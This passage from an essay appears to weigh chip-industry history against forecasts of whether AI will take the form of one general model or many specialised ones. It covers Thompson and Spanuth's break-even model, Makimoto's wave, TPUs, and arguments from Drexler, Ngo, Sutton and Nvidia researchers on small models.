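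A *Pac-Man* cabinet and a home console both contain a general-purpose processor, but only the console's owner uses it to run different games, by changing the cartridge. Faggin and colleagues divide the whole market similarly, into computers that users can program and embedded processors, which control a product and run whatever its maker installed. When Intel announced the 4004, they expected embedded processors to be the main market, and in 1996 it was still much larger in units than the market for user-programmable computers.

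Makers of embedded products mostly wanted a chip that did one thing. In the 4004's chip set, the factory wrote each customer's program permanently into the ROM with a mask, a pattern that shapes the layers of the chip. All About Circuits, an electronics site, describes the TMS1000 as a chip for designers who knew exactly what the product would do and would not need to change it after release. Intel's 1976 microcontrollers came with either an EPROM, a reprogrammable memory that suited prototypes and small production runs, or a program fixed at the factory. Many buyers therefore bought reprogrammable chips for development and chips with fixed programs for the products they shipped.

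Buyers also chose the smallest chip that would do. More than half of the microcontrollers manufactured in 1995 were 4-bit devices, roughly as capable as the 4004's chip set, although far better ones had been on sale for years. Simpler parts survived as well. By Moore's figures, world production of bipolar circuits, an older type that included many simple logic chips, rose from about 850 million in 1972 to about 2.5 billion in 1978. Moore concluded that complex and simple chips more often coexist than replace each other. Shapira's statement that "the whole electronics industry" would abandon application-specific circuits is too strong, at least for the 1970s.

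The history of microcontrollers can therefore support two opposite forecasts about AI. General systems will be everywhere if an AI model is like the bare chip, but narrow, fixed systems will be everywhere if it is like the chip with its program installed, which is what the customer buys. That history doesn't establish which comparison is correct.

However, one difference between chips and models counts against the first forecast. A microcontroller in a toothbrush could run a lift, but only if somebody installed a program for it. A general model told to control a toothbrush still has its other abilities. Microcontrollers are therefore weak evidence that manufacturers will ship products with many working abilities and use only one. They are better evidence that manufacturers will start from a common base and fix it to a single job, which is close to what the engineer proposed.

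Cars offer a more recent but limited test. For decades carmakers added a small controller for each new function, such as the engine, the brakes or the windows, until a single car could contain dozens. Several carmakers are now moving many of these functions into a few central computers, partly to reduce wiring and partly so that they can update the software after sale. This counts against the idea that technology naturally settles on separate, frozen controllers. But the central computers still run separate programs that engineers wrote for particular functions, and small controllers remain close to the sensors and motors. The hardware has become more general and the programs easier to change, but no single program can do everything. The shift supports the "general systems everywhere" reading for chips, and is little evidence of whether a carmaker would want one general AI model to control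 the whole car.

### A theorem for computation but none for goals

Turing described his universal machine in 1936, but manufacturers went on designing fixed circuits for decades. His result explains why they could switch to programmable chips at all, but not why they switched when they did. The other half of Shapira's analogy needs an equivalent result for goals.

Turing proved that there is a machine U that, given a description of any machine M and any input x, produces the same output as M would, and runs forever if M does. Real chips fall short of this because their memory is finite, but engineers know precisely what the limit is. The 4004, for example, could address about 4,000 bytes of program.

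To state a similar theorem about goals, someone would have to define what an AI must do with a goal to pass. A universal machine has to give the same output as the machine it imitates, but steering towards a goal has no single correct output, as one commenter on *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* objected. In the same discussion, Shapira counts people as goal-complete because many of them can make plans that score "much better than random" on "a very broad range" of goals. Both phrases are matters of degree, and someone would have to make them precise before stating a theorem.

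The definition of goal-complete excludes a program that tries random actions forever only because it includes the word "effectively". Shapira compared that program to a Turing machine that lists every possible output. The comparison fails because a universal machine must stop with the right answer whenever the machine it imitates does. The listing machine never stops, so Turing's definition immediately excludes it.

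The no-free-lunch theorem, which a reader raised against the post, shows why "effectively" is hard to define for all goals. For example, suppose three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, with all eight ways of filling them equally likely. Someone looking for a 1 has a one-half chance of finding it in whichever box she opens first. Whatever she finds, her chance with the next box is also one half, because half of the fillings that match what she has seen have a 1 in that box. No strategy for choosing boxes therefore does better than choosing at random.

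Now suppose that only two fillings occur, 1-1-0 and 0-1-1. Opening the middle box first always succeeds because both fillings have a 1 there, while opening an end box first succeeds half the time. Ruling out some fillings would not be enough without a pattern like this. If the only fillings were 1-0-0, 0-1-0 and 0-0-1, all equally likely, every order of opening the boxes would do equally well. So the reply that real goals are not drawn at random works only if those goals follow patterns that a system can exploit. If they do, the system can do much better than chance at the goals that matter.

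One reader had argued instead that the theorem doesn't apply because physics allows only some arrangements of the world. The objector correctly answered that somebody might still want any of the arrangements physics allows. He did agree with Shapira about goals that are easy to put into words. The theorem also assumes that the searcher learns about the goal only by trying options one at a time, but a goal-complete AI receives a description of its goal, as if someone had told the woman with the boxes where to look.

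The objection therefore reveals a problem with the definition, but it doesn't show that a very capable general AI is impossible. No system meets the definition if "effectively" requires success on average over all goals, but dropping the word would let a random searcher qualify, since it will open every box given enough tries. Shapira needs a version in between that specifies a range of goals and a level of success. The claim that AI will reach that level is then a prediction about engineering that no theorem supports.

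Busicom's engineers once asked Mazor how a general processor would print negative results in red, which their own printer chip could have done directly. He could be confident that some program would do it. He only had to show that the program would be short and fast enough, so he wrote sample code. Someone who asks whether a general AI can pursue a new goal has no such guarantee and has to find out by trying it.

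## When specialised chips beat general ones

General chips had stayed ahead by improving rapidly, but that improvement slowed after about 2004, and some work began to move back to specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth modelled when a buyer should switch from general chips to specialised ones. In their model, slower improvement in general chips is enough to make specialised ones worth designing, even if those haven't got any better.

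A specialised chip is faster because its designers know what it will calculate. The designers of a general processor have to allow for almost any program, so they give much of its area to cache, a small memory that reduces the time spent waiting for data. Designers of a chip for a narrow class of calculations can use that space for more arithmetic circuits. The gain is greatest when a job splits into many independent calculations, follows a regular pattern, rarely needs new data from memory and can tolerate rounded numbers.

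The most common specialised processor is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images on screens. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Nvidia GPU with an Intel server processor. The GPU ran at about a third of the clock speed but could do 3,584 calculations at once, against 28. This suited deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, because most of the work is multiplying large arrays of numbers. Nvidia reported a speed-up of more than 35-fold for one image-recognition network. Intel, which sells general processors, has disputed such comparisons. In 2010 its researchers argued that the comparisons often used badly tuned software for the general processor. After tuning that software, they found that the GPU was about 2.5 times as fast.

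Some work gains almost nothing from specialised chips. Credit card companies and other businesses would buy enough database chips to pay for a special design, but an expert told Thompson and Spanuth that no such chip was in wide use. Customers' transactions arrive unpredictably, and processing them in parallel is dangerous. If an account holds $125 and two $100 withdrawals arrive together, a chip that checked them separately would approve both.

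### The break-even model

Imagine a buyer with enough money for one specialised chip. The buyer could instead spend the same sum on a succession of general chips, replacing each after a few years with a better one. The specialised chip starts out ahead, and the general ones gradually catch up. The specialised chip is worth buying when

P_s/P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

P_s is the performance of the specialised chip, and P_u is the performance of a general chip bought today. T is the number of years for which the price of one specialised chip would pay for general ones. λ is the yearly rate at which general chips' performance per dollar improves, and r = ln(1 + λ) is the equivalent continuous rate.

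The right-hand side is the average performance of the general chips over the T years, as a multiple of today's. After t years a new general chip performs at P_u × e^(rt). Adding this up from now until year T gives P_u × (e^(rT) − 1)/r, and dividing by T gives the average.

T depends on how many specialised chips share the cost of the design:

T = (m/2)(1 + F/(κN))

Here m is the number of years a buyer keeps a general chip, F is the fixed cost of developing the specialised chip, N is the number produced, and κ is the cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind. Each specialised chip costs κ + F/N. Thompson and Spanuth judge from Intel's accounts that a general chip's share of fixed costs roughly equals its manufacturing cost, so a general chip costs about 2κ. They assume that sellers add the same markup to both, so the markup cancels out. T is the specialised chip's cost divided by the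 general chip's cost, multiplied by m.

They set m at 4 years and κ at $50, which is Intel's 2015 manufacturing costs of about $20 billion divided by the roughly 400 million processors it sold. F is $30 million for a chip on an older manufacturing process, while one on the newest process would have cost about $80 million in 2018. Price data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics give a λ of 48% for 2000–2004 and 8% for 2008–2013. Performance per dollar improves about 50-fold in a decade at 48% a year, but only doubles at 8%.

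Suppose a company makes 167,000 specialised chips while λ is 48%. Each chip carries about $180 of development cost, so it costs $230, against $100 for a general one. For $230, the company could buy 2.3 general chips, enough for 9.2 years of use (T). With r at 0.392, rT is 3.6 and the right-hand side is 9.9, so the specialised chip has to be about ten times as fast to break even. New general chips would overtake it after about six years, but its early lead would make up for that. If λ is 8% instead, the prices and T stay the same and the required speed-up drops to about 1.5-fold.

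The table gives Thompson and Spanuth's break-even volumes, with the values of T that follow from them.

| Speed-up over a general chip | Chips needed at λ = 48% | T in years | Chips needed at λ = 8% | T in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

The formula gives a figure closer to 84,000 for the last volume. In the early 2000s, a company that needed 83,000 chips could justify designing its own only if it expected a 100-fold speed-up, but a decade later a 2-fold speed-up was enough.

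The values of T show a weakness in the model, since nobody keeps a chip for 46 years, let alone 82. They are so long because the model lets the buyer spread purchases of general chips over time but requires payment for the specialised one at the start. Suppose instead that the buyer scraps both kinds after four years, and that the work can run on many general chips in parallel. The specialised chip then pays for itself if its speed-up is greater than the ratio of the two prices. That takes about 3,000 chips for a 100-fold speed-up, 32,000 for 10-fold and 200,000 for 2-fold. These figures don't depend on λ, because the buyer makes every purchase on the first day. For work that can be spread across many chips, as most AI work can, the slowdown in general processors may therefore matter less than Thompson and Spanuth suggest.

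The value of λ is uncertain too, because economists disagree about how to adjust chip prices for quality. On a standard test of speed, general processors improved by 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 and by 22% a year afterwards. If λ were 22%, a specialised chip with a 10-fold speed-up would break even at about 74,000 chips, nearly three times as many as at 8%.

### The cost of rewriting software

Most existing programs won't run on a specialised chip until somebody rewrites them. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost at $11 a line, assuming a programmer who earns $75,000 a year and writes five lines an hour. Rewriting a program of 100,000 lines then adds about $1 million to F, which raises the break-even volumes by around 4%. Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million to rewrite, if it could run on such a chip at all. That would multiply every volume in the table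 by more than 17, so a 10-fold speed-up at λ = 8% would need about 470,000 chips to break even instead of 27,000.

A company that has paid to rewrite its software for a specialised chip would have to pay again to go back to general ones. Even if general chips began improving quickly again, the company would not return until they were clearly better than the specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth therefore expect the switch to outlast the slowdown that caused it.

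Programming difficulty has also stopped buyers from switching to specialised chips at all. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed a specialised processor called Cell, which went into the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. They discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was so hard to program. Almost every computer already had a GPU to draw its screen, but few programmers used it for anything else until Nvidia created CUDA, a programming language for running other kinds of work on GPUs. CUDA made it easier to move programs off general processors, but it also tied them to Nvidia's chips.

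### Motors, phones and a shrinking market

Thompson and Spanuth contrast processors with Hamilton-Beach's home motor, which might have lasted if its sales had paid for rapid improvement. One design could eventually have been strong enough for a blender and as cheap as the motor in a small fan. Instead, powerful motors stayed expensive, and by 2017 household motors ranged from 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 watts in a blender. Food processors still partly follow the home motor's approach, using one powerful motor for several attachments.

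The comparison with chips is inexact because "general" has two meanings. The home motor was a single unit that several appliances shared, whereas a microcontroller is a single design of which each appliance has its own copy. Households stopped sharing motors between appliances, but for the most part they had never shared microcontrollers that way. The personal computer is the closest match to the home motor because it does many jobs in turn, and Thompson and Spanuth found that it was still the most general of the main computing platforms.

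Phones had gone much further towards specialisation. By 2018 general processors filled less than 20% of the area of an iPhone's main chip, a share that had stayed level or fallen slightly across eight generations. The rest of the chip held specialised circuits, including a graphics processor, a motion coprocessor and, in the newest models, a section for neural networks. Phones use specialised circuits mainly to save battery life, since they need less power for the same calculation. However, area is a poor guide to importance, because the general processor still runs the operating system and most of the code in the phone's apps.

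For decades computers were a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across many industries and improves as its use spreads. Better general chips attracted more buyers, whose money paid for still better chips. Thompson and Spanuth's larger claim was that this cycle had gone into reverse. When general chips improve slowly, buyers replace them less often and some switch to specialised ones. Chipmakers then have less revenue to spend on the next generation, which arrives later and offers a smaller improvement.

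Rising manufacturing costs made this worse. A factory for the next generation of chips cost about $7 billion in 2017. The cost of factories and process development was rising by 13% a year, while the chip market grew by 5%. In 2002–2003, 25 companies could make the most advanced chips. By 2014–2016 only four could, and one of those, GlobalFoundries, then dropped out. Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split into a fast lane for applications with their own chips and a slow lane for everything else.

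### The wheel of reincarnation

Their account describes a single shift, from general to specialised chips. Computer designers had already noticed that work can move back and forth between general and specialised hardware many times. In 1968 T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland, who designed computer displays, described how they had kept improving a display processor until they were almost back where they started.

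The earliest computer displays drew one dot at a time, on instructions from the main computer. The screen went black whenever the computer was doing other work, so engineers built separate hardware that read a list of dots from memory and kept redrawing them. Programmers wanted to change part of a picture without copying the whole list, so the engineers let the hardware jump from one list to another. Next they let it reuse a stored shape, such as the letter A, at different places on the screen. They then added arithmetic, so that it could work out the dots along a line, and the ability to choose between instructions depending on a result.

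The display hardware had now become a general computer. Because it was spending its time on calculations instead of redrawing the screen, it needed simple display hardware of its own. Each addition had been a sensible improvement, but together they had brought Myer and Sutherland back to the original simple design, plus one extra general computer. They called this process the wheel of reincarnation.

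They escaped by looking at the whole system instead of the latest bottleneck. They accepted that an efficient display needs enough instructions of its own to count as a small processor. How much more it needs depends largely on its distance from the main computer, because a display at the end of a long line can't borrow computing power as easily as one in the same room. The choice still had a large effect on cost. Sutherland (1970), in *Computer Displays*, put the display processor at more than half the cost of many display systems and thought that its design was far from settled.

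Programmers later used the phrase for any job that moves to special hardware for speed and then returns to the main processor. The entry *wheel of reincarnation* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists several turns of this cycle in graphics and at least one or two in communications and in floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with fractions. GPUs have since repeated the cycle. Early ones carried out a fixed series of drawing steps. Designers then made them programmable, so scientists could use them for other calculations. Later, designers added special circuits for the matrix multiplication in neural networks.

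### Makimoto's wave

In 1987 Tsugio Makimoto, who had joined Hitachi's semiconductor division in 1959, noticed that the industry as a whole seemed to alternate every ten years between standard chips, which a maker sells to many customers, and custom chips, which it designs for one customer or use. A British trade paper named the pattern Makimoto's wave in 1991. The table follows *Implications of Makimoto's Wave* (Makimoto, 2013).

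| Years | Direction | Typical products |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1967 | Standard | Interchangeable transistors |
| 1967–1977 | Custom | Chips for calculators and watches |
| 1977–1987 | Standard | Microprocessors |
| 1987–1997 | Custom | Chips designed for one application |
| 1997–2007 | Standard | Chips that customers program themselves |
| 2007–2017 | Custom | Phone and tablet chips, such as Apple's A5 and A6 |
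| 2017–2027 (forecast) | Standard | Large, flexible chips for many uses |

Makimoto explains the pattern with a pendulum. Customers want high performance, low power and products that differ from their rivals', all of which favour custom chips. They also want low initial costs, quick delivery and the freedom to change their minds, which favour standard ones. An invention such as the microprocessor pushes the industry one way until the neglected wants pull it back. The swings need not each last ten years for this mechanism to work.

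Makimoto reports one successful forecast from his wave. In *The Hot Decade of Field Programmable Technologies*, he writes that he predicted in 1987 that chips customers could program themselves would be prominent from about 1997 to 2007. They did spread in those years. But in 1987 he had only three decades of alternation between standard and custom chips to go on, and the labels leave room for judgment. He describes the programmable chips as "standardized in manufacturing but customized in applications", so they could have been classed as either.

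Makimoto expected that between 2017 and 2027 chips would become so complex that custom designs would cost too much for many uses, and that the industry would turn to flexible ones. Thompson and Spanuth predicted the opposite for the same years. The trade press noticed the conflict. *The Other Side Of Makimoto's Wave*, in Semiconductor Engineering, describes a "huge resurgence" of custom hardware as a swing away from flexible chips.

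By Makimoto's classification, anyone who assumed that the next decade would continue the last would have been wrong every time from 1967 to 2017. Supercomputers also shifted towards general chips from 1980 to 2010, then back towards specialised ones from 2010 to 2018. Many early supercomputers used specialised hardware, but their owners gradually moved to large numbers of general processors. Until 2010 only a handful of the 500 fastest had specialised processors. The share of new entries that used them then rose by about 3 percentage points a year. Shapira's arcade games date from the mid-1970s to 1980, when general processors were gaining ground, so he couldn't have known from the games alone whether the trend would last.

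Studying a longer period helps only if the forecaster also knows what caused each reversal. Thompson and Spanuth's model has an advantage over the wave here because it includes quantities that would reverse the trend if they changed, and anyone can check whether they have.

### From Google's TPU to chips for one model

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) fits the model well. In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its neural networks would need twice as much data-centre capacity. It decided to design a chip just for neural networks and developed the first version in 15 months. Outside experts put the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars. Google claimed a gain equal to seven years of Moore's law, and Thompson and Spanuth use a 10-fold speed-up as typical across several applications. At λ = 8%, Google would have needed about 27,000 chips to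 break even, which is plausible given its data centres.

The first TPU could run neural networks but not train them. The second, in 2017, could do both, so the chip became less specialised within one generation. Google said the new version trained a translation model eight times as fast as the leading GPUs, though Nvidia complained that Google had compared its TPUs with an older GPU.

By 2025 Google had reached its seventh generation of TPU, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all had their own AI chips. The volumes are now far above the model's thresholds. In October 2025 Amazon announced that a group of its data centres was running nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips for the AI developer Anthropic. The same month, Anthropic said it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. With the model's original costs and a volume of a million chips, a specialised chip breaks even if it is twice as fast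 as a general one when λ = 48%, or 13% faster when λ = 8%.

These companies' alternative to a specialised chip is now an Nvidia GPU rather than a CPU, so P_u and λ should describe GPUs, which have been improving quickly. The assumption of equal markups also fails. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia kept about 75% of its revenue after the direct costs of its products, so customers paid roughly four times those costs. Suppose a GPU costs $50 to make and sells for $200, and a large buyer can develop its own chip for $30 million and make a million of them for $50 each. With development included, each of the buyer's chips costs $80. If both chips last four years, the buyer comes out ahead as long as its own is more than 40% as fast as the GPU. Real AI chips cost far more to design and make, and firms that help with custom designs, such as Broadcom, also charge a markup. Still, a large buyer can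 have good reason to design a chip that is slower than Nvidia's.

The largest AI developers seem less tied to one chip by their software than Thompson and Spanuth feared. Anthropic, for example, uses TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. At Thompson and Spanuth's rate, rewriting even a million lines of code would cost about $11 million, a small sum compared with the tens of billions of dollars Anthropic said its TPU expansion was worth. A university laboratory with a few dozen GPUs has much less reason to rewrite its code for another chip.

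A few start-ups have specialised much further. In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, the family of neural networks behind nearly all large language models. In February 2026 Taalas, a Canadian company, presented a chip with one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. Taalas claimed very high speeds and said it could produce a chip for a new model in about two months. Intel's early customers similarly had their calculator programs fixed in ROM.

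The risk with such a chip is that its model goes out of date. Thompson and Spanuth note that demand for a design can build up over time as well as across users, but only if the calculation stays the same. Suppose a company makes 30,000 single-model chips at the costs in their paper. Each costs $1,050, or 10.5 times the price of a general chip, so over four years it has to be 10.5 times as fast. If the company replaces the model after one year, when a general chip would have lasted all four, the single-model chip has to be 42 times as fast. Single-model chips are therefore better suited to jobs that an old model does well enough, such as sorting customer messages, than to jobs where users always want the newest model.

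### Whether computing fragmented

Thompson and Spanuth were right that specialised chips would take over the heaviest work. In 2017 Intel's revenue was more than six times Nvidia's. By 2024 Nvidia's was more than twice Intel's, and most of it came from data centres.

This is weaker support for their explanation than it appears. They divided users of specialised chips into those who switched because of the slowdown and those who would have switched anyway, and they thought deep learning probably belonged in the second group. If so, AI chips would have spread even if general processors had kept improving at 48% a year. Ordinary applications that moved off general processors because those had stopped improving would be better evidence, but there are fewer clear examples of them.

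Their prediction about money has been less accurate. They expected specialised chips to rely mostly on older manufacturing processes, leaving sales of general processors to fund new ones. Instead, AI chip companies have become some of the most important customers for advanced manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others, said that AI accelerators brought in around 15% of its revenue in 2024. General processors can use the factories and processes this money helps fund. AMD's largest server processor had 32 cores in 2017 and 192 in 2024, although core counts don't show how much performance per dollar improved.

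Computing has not divided into isolated groups, each with its own chips, software and algorithms. In the 2021 version of their paper, Thompson and Spanuth expected specialisation to become narrower than it had been with GPUs, because designing a chip would now be worthwhile even if few were made. Narrower chips do exist, but GPUs are still the most widely used AI chips, and TPUs run many different models. Speech recognition, translation and image labelling once used different methods, but all now rely on neural networks, which require large numbers of matrix multiplications. A chip specialised for that calculation can therefore serve a very wide range of tasks. GPUs now have a cycle much like that of microprocessors, in which sales to many industries pay for better chips.

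Thompson and Spanuth foresaw part of this. They predicted that programmers would change their algorithms to suit existing fast hardware, as the pioneers of deep learning had done with GPUs. They gave climate modellers as an example of a group at risk of being left behind, because they were too few to pay for a chip of their own and mostly used ordinary processors. Weather forecasters, who solve similar equations, have since found a solution. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a neural network alongside its conventional forecasting model. The neural network allowed it to use chips that other industries had paid to develop.

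## One general model or many specialised ones

Weather forecasters, translators and speech engineers can now use the same chips without running the same network. A data centre full of identical GPUs can serve one general model to every customer, or thousands of specialised models to different customers. So we can't tell from the history of chips how many models developers will build. People trying to predict this have mostly looked to other histories, such as how engineers organise software or which methods have won in AI research.

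### Services or a single system

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for specialised systems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He started from how people make AI systems, which is through research and development, and from what they want the systems for, which is to perform tasks. In outline:

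1. Research and development consists of many different tasks, which developers can automate with specialised tools.
2. Some of these are the tasks of AI research itself, so automating them speeds up the making of further tools.
3. Developers end up with services for almost anything people want done, including a service that builds whatever service is missing.

Conclusion: the collection is generally intelligent as a whole, although it needs no general agent inside it.

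Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services. He thought it fitted ordinary software engineering, where programmers build large systems from parts with limited jobs. He gave translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. A translation system may need to know a great deal about the world, but it only turns one text into another.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought that many complex tasks are hard to divide between services. For example, to write his comments he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service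 could do the understanding and another the writing. He also noted that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build those once, in one system.

Ngo objected to modules whose roles people chose, or can at least understand, rather than to modules as such. He expected systems built from them to do worse than systems that learn their own internal divisions in training. In 2019, systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems that people had divided up by hand, even on the simpler tasks of the time.

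A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early predecessor of GPT-4. In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This undercut his argument that a single system with so many functions would be too complex to build, though he didn't think it decisive. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had supposed. He still thought his account described the world well, because developers and users adapt a general model to each job with fine-tuning and prompts, and its generality makes that easier.

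That defence makes the prediction harder to test. If one model with a thousand prompts counts as a thousand services, almost any way of selling AI by the task fits Drexler's prediction. He also hoped that services would compete with and check each other. Copies of one model are poor at this because they share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) compared AI systems that developers train one task at a time to electricity and computers. Electricity is a general technology, but engineers had to design a separate way of applying it to each job. Computers can process any kind of input, but programmers have to write detailed instructions for each piece of software. Ngo contrasted AI trained task by task with systems that generalise, which do well on tasks they have had little or no practice at, as GPT-3 had begun to do with language.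 He expected generalisation to matter most for jobs like running a company, where nobody can collect millions of practice runs.

Shapira also argues from computers, but he is thinking of the chip, which stays the same from job to job, while Ngo is thinking of the program, which somebody has to write for each job.

Ngo's best evidence for generalisation was a single example, our own species, which evolved in one environment and now does jobs that never existed there. Evolution couldn't copy a skilled person while leaving out the skills a job doesn't need, whereas developers can attempt this with AI systems through distillation. Even if Ngo is right about how AI systems become capable, specialised copies might still do most of the work. His 2019 comments contain a counterargument, which is that if a system could pick up new tasks as fast as people do, its owner wouldn't have to retrain anything.

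### Seventy years of AI research

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) as a reason to expect one big model. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling price of computation.

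His examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first, then stopped helping, and eventually held the field back.

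This lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a narrow product. The program that beat Kasparov ran on special hardware and could only play chess. AlphaZero later learned chess, Go and shogi with a single method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. So the lesson is compatible with thousands of specialised models, as long as developers train them rather than hand-code expert knowledge.

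In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks which class of problems Sutton's lesson holds for. Chess and Go have clear winners, and programs can play themselves as often as computation allows. Many commercial jobs have neither feature. Timescale matters too, because Sutton says that knowledge built in by hand helps in the short term. A company that plans to discard its specialised model next year has much less reason to worry that the model will stop improving than a researcher who spends a career on such a system.

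### Language models as 1960s computers

In a talk in June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, compared language models to operating systems. In his comparison, the model acts as the processor, and its context window (the text it can take into account at once) acts as the memory. An application such as a code editor can run on any of several models, much as some programs run on both Windows and Linux. He likened the current state of the industry to computing in the 1960s. Computation is expensive, so it stays in central machines that users share over a network, an arrangement known in the 1960s as time-sharing.

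The comparison is useful because the cause of time-sharing is well known. A computer cost too much to sit idle while one person thought about what to type next. When processors became cheap enough to leave idle, people got their own machines. If the same cause operates in AI, models will move onto phones and laptops once they are cheap enough to leave unused for most of the day. But the personal computer was as general as the mainframe, so this history is a better guide to where models will run than to how specialised they will be. Later that month Karpathy described a model he thought might run on such devices. It would have a few billion parameters and give up encyclopaedic knowledge, looking things up or calling a larger model when it needed to.

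The comparison is weakest on how work is divided. An operating system leaves most of the work to its applications, but a general model can do much of an application's work itself, so its developer can build the application's functions into its own product. An operating system also carries out the same instruction the same way each time, while a language model may not. Karpathy acknowledged in the talk that models are brilliant at some tasks but make errors on others that no person would make, and he advised developers to build products that let people check the output quickly.

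### The case for small models

Nvidia researchers have argued that the general model is already the wrong default for agents. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough to be practical for one user. In 2025 this meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nvidia sells chips to run models of every size and develops small models itself, so it has a commercial interest in the debate, but no obvious commercial reason to argue against large models.

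The researchers argue that much of an agent's work consists of a few narrow requests, such as turning a sentence into a correctly formatted command, repeated with little variation. A developer buys a model that can do almost anything, then writes long prompts to confine it to these tasks. A small model fine-tuned on those requests could handle them equally well, and serving a model of 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning takes only a few GPU-hours, and the developer can collect training data by recording the agent's requests and the large model's answers. The researchers suggest collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples, grouping similar requests, training a small model for each group and repeating the process as usage changes.

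*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) estimates that small models could take over some of the large-model calls in three open-source agents: 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These figures are judgments based on reading about what each agent does, rather than on replacing the models and measuring the results. A later survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), also favours using small models, with large ones kept as a fallback for the hardest requests.

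A common objection is that the larger of two models from the same generation does better at any language task, however narrow. The Nvidia researchers answer that this compares models with the same design and no special training, whereas a small model can have a design suited to its size, extra training on the task and more time to reason. They add that agents break problems into steps so simple that a broad understanding of language hardly helps. This last answer holds only if somebody can divide the task, which Ngo denied.

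They find it harder to answer the objection that a small model's machines would often sit idle, and say the question is still open. A provider of a general model can keep its GPUs busy because requests arrive from everywhere, while a company with its own small model has only its own requests. Suppose the small model is ten times cheaper to run on a fully used machine. If the company's machine is busy 5% of the time and the provider's 50%, the two models cost the same per request. The same economics favoured time-sharing. One partial solution is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. A provider can then keep one base model in memory and swap in each customer's additional weights, so that many specialised models share a machine.

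*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a prize on AI forecasting, goes much further. Its writer bets that, with equal data and computation, 1,000 narrow networks will outperform one general system at any real business or military objective. But if all 1,000 networks need to understand English, each has to learn it with a thousandth of the computation. Developers can avoid this by deriving the narrow networks from a general model, but then most of the networks' ability comes from that model. The writer also argues that a network with frozen weights can't carry out a multi-step plan because it can't remember which steps it has completed. Today's agents get around this by writing notes to themselves.

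### How long a specialised model has to pay for itself

Thompson and Spanuth's break-even rule for chips also roughly indicates when specialising a model is worthwhile. Here, performance is the amount of work a dollar buys, and r is the yearly rate at which general models improve. T, the payback time, is still how long the money spent on the specialised option would have paid for general ones. At a tenfold saving, the low end of the Nvidia researchers' range, specialising is worthwhile as long as (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT) is no more than 10, so rT can be at most about 3.6.

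| Yearly improvement in the general option | Where the rate comes from | Longest payback time |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | General chips, 2008–2013 | 47 years |
| 48% | General chips, 2000–2004 | 9.2 years |
| Fivefold | AI models, low estimate | 2.2 years |
| Tenfold | AI models, high estimate | 1.6 years |

The calculation is only an illustration, since Thompson and Spanuth built the rule for hardware, but it shows that a larger initial advantage helps a specialised model little when general models improve this fast. At fivefold improvement, raising the advantage from tenfold to thirtyfold extends the payback time only from 2.2 years to 3.1.

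The fivefold and tenfold rates come from *The Price of Progress* (2025). Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used benchmark scores and archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. They counted all the tokens (words or pieces of words) a model used on the test, because newer models often cost less per token but use many more. For the best-value models, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms.

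Prices fell at very different rates around this average. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Specialised models tend to take over easy, repetitive work, so the slower rate may be the relevant one. At that rate, the payback time rises to 6.8 years.

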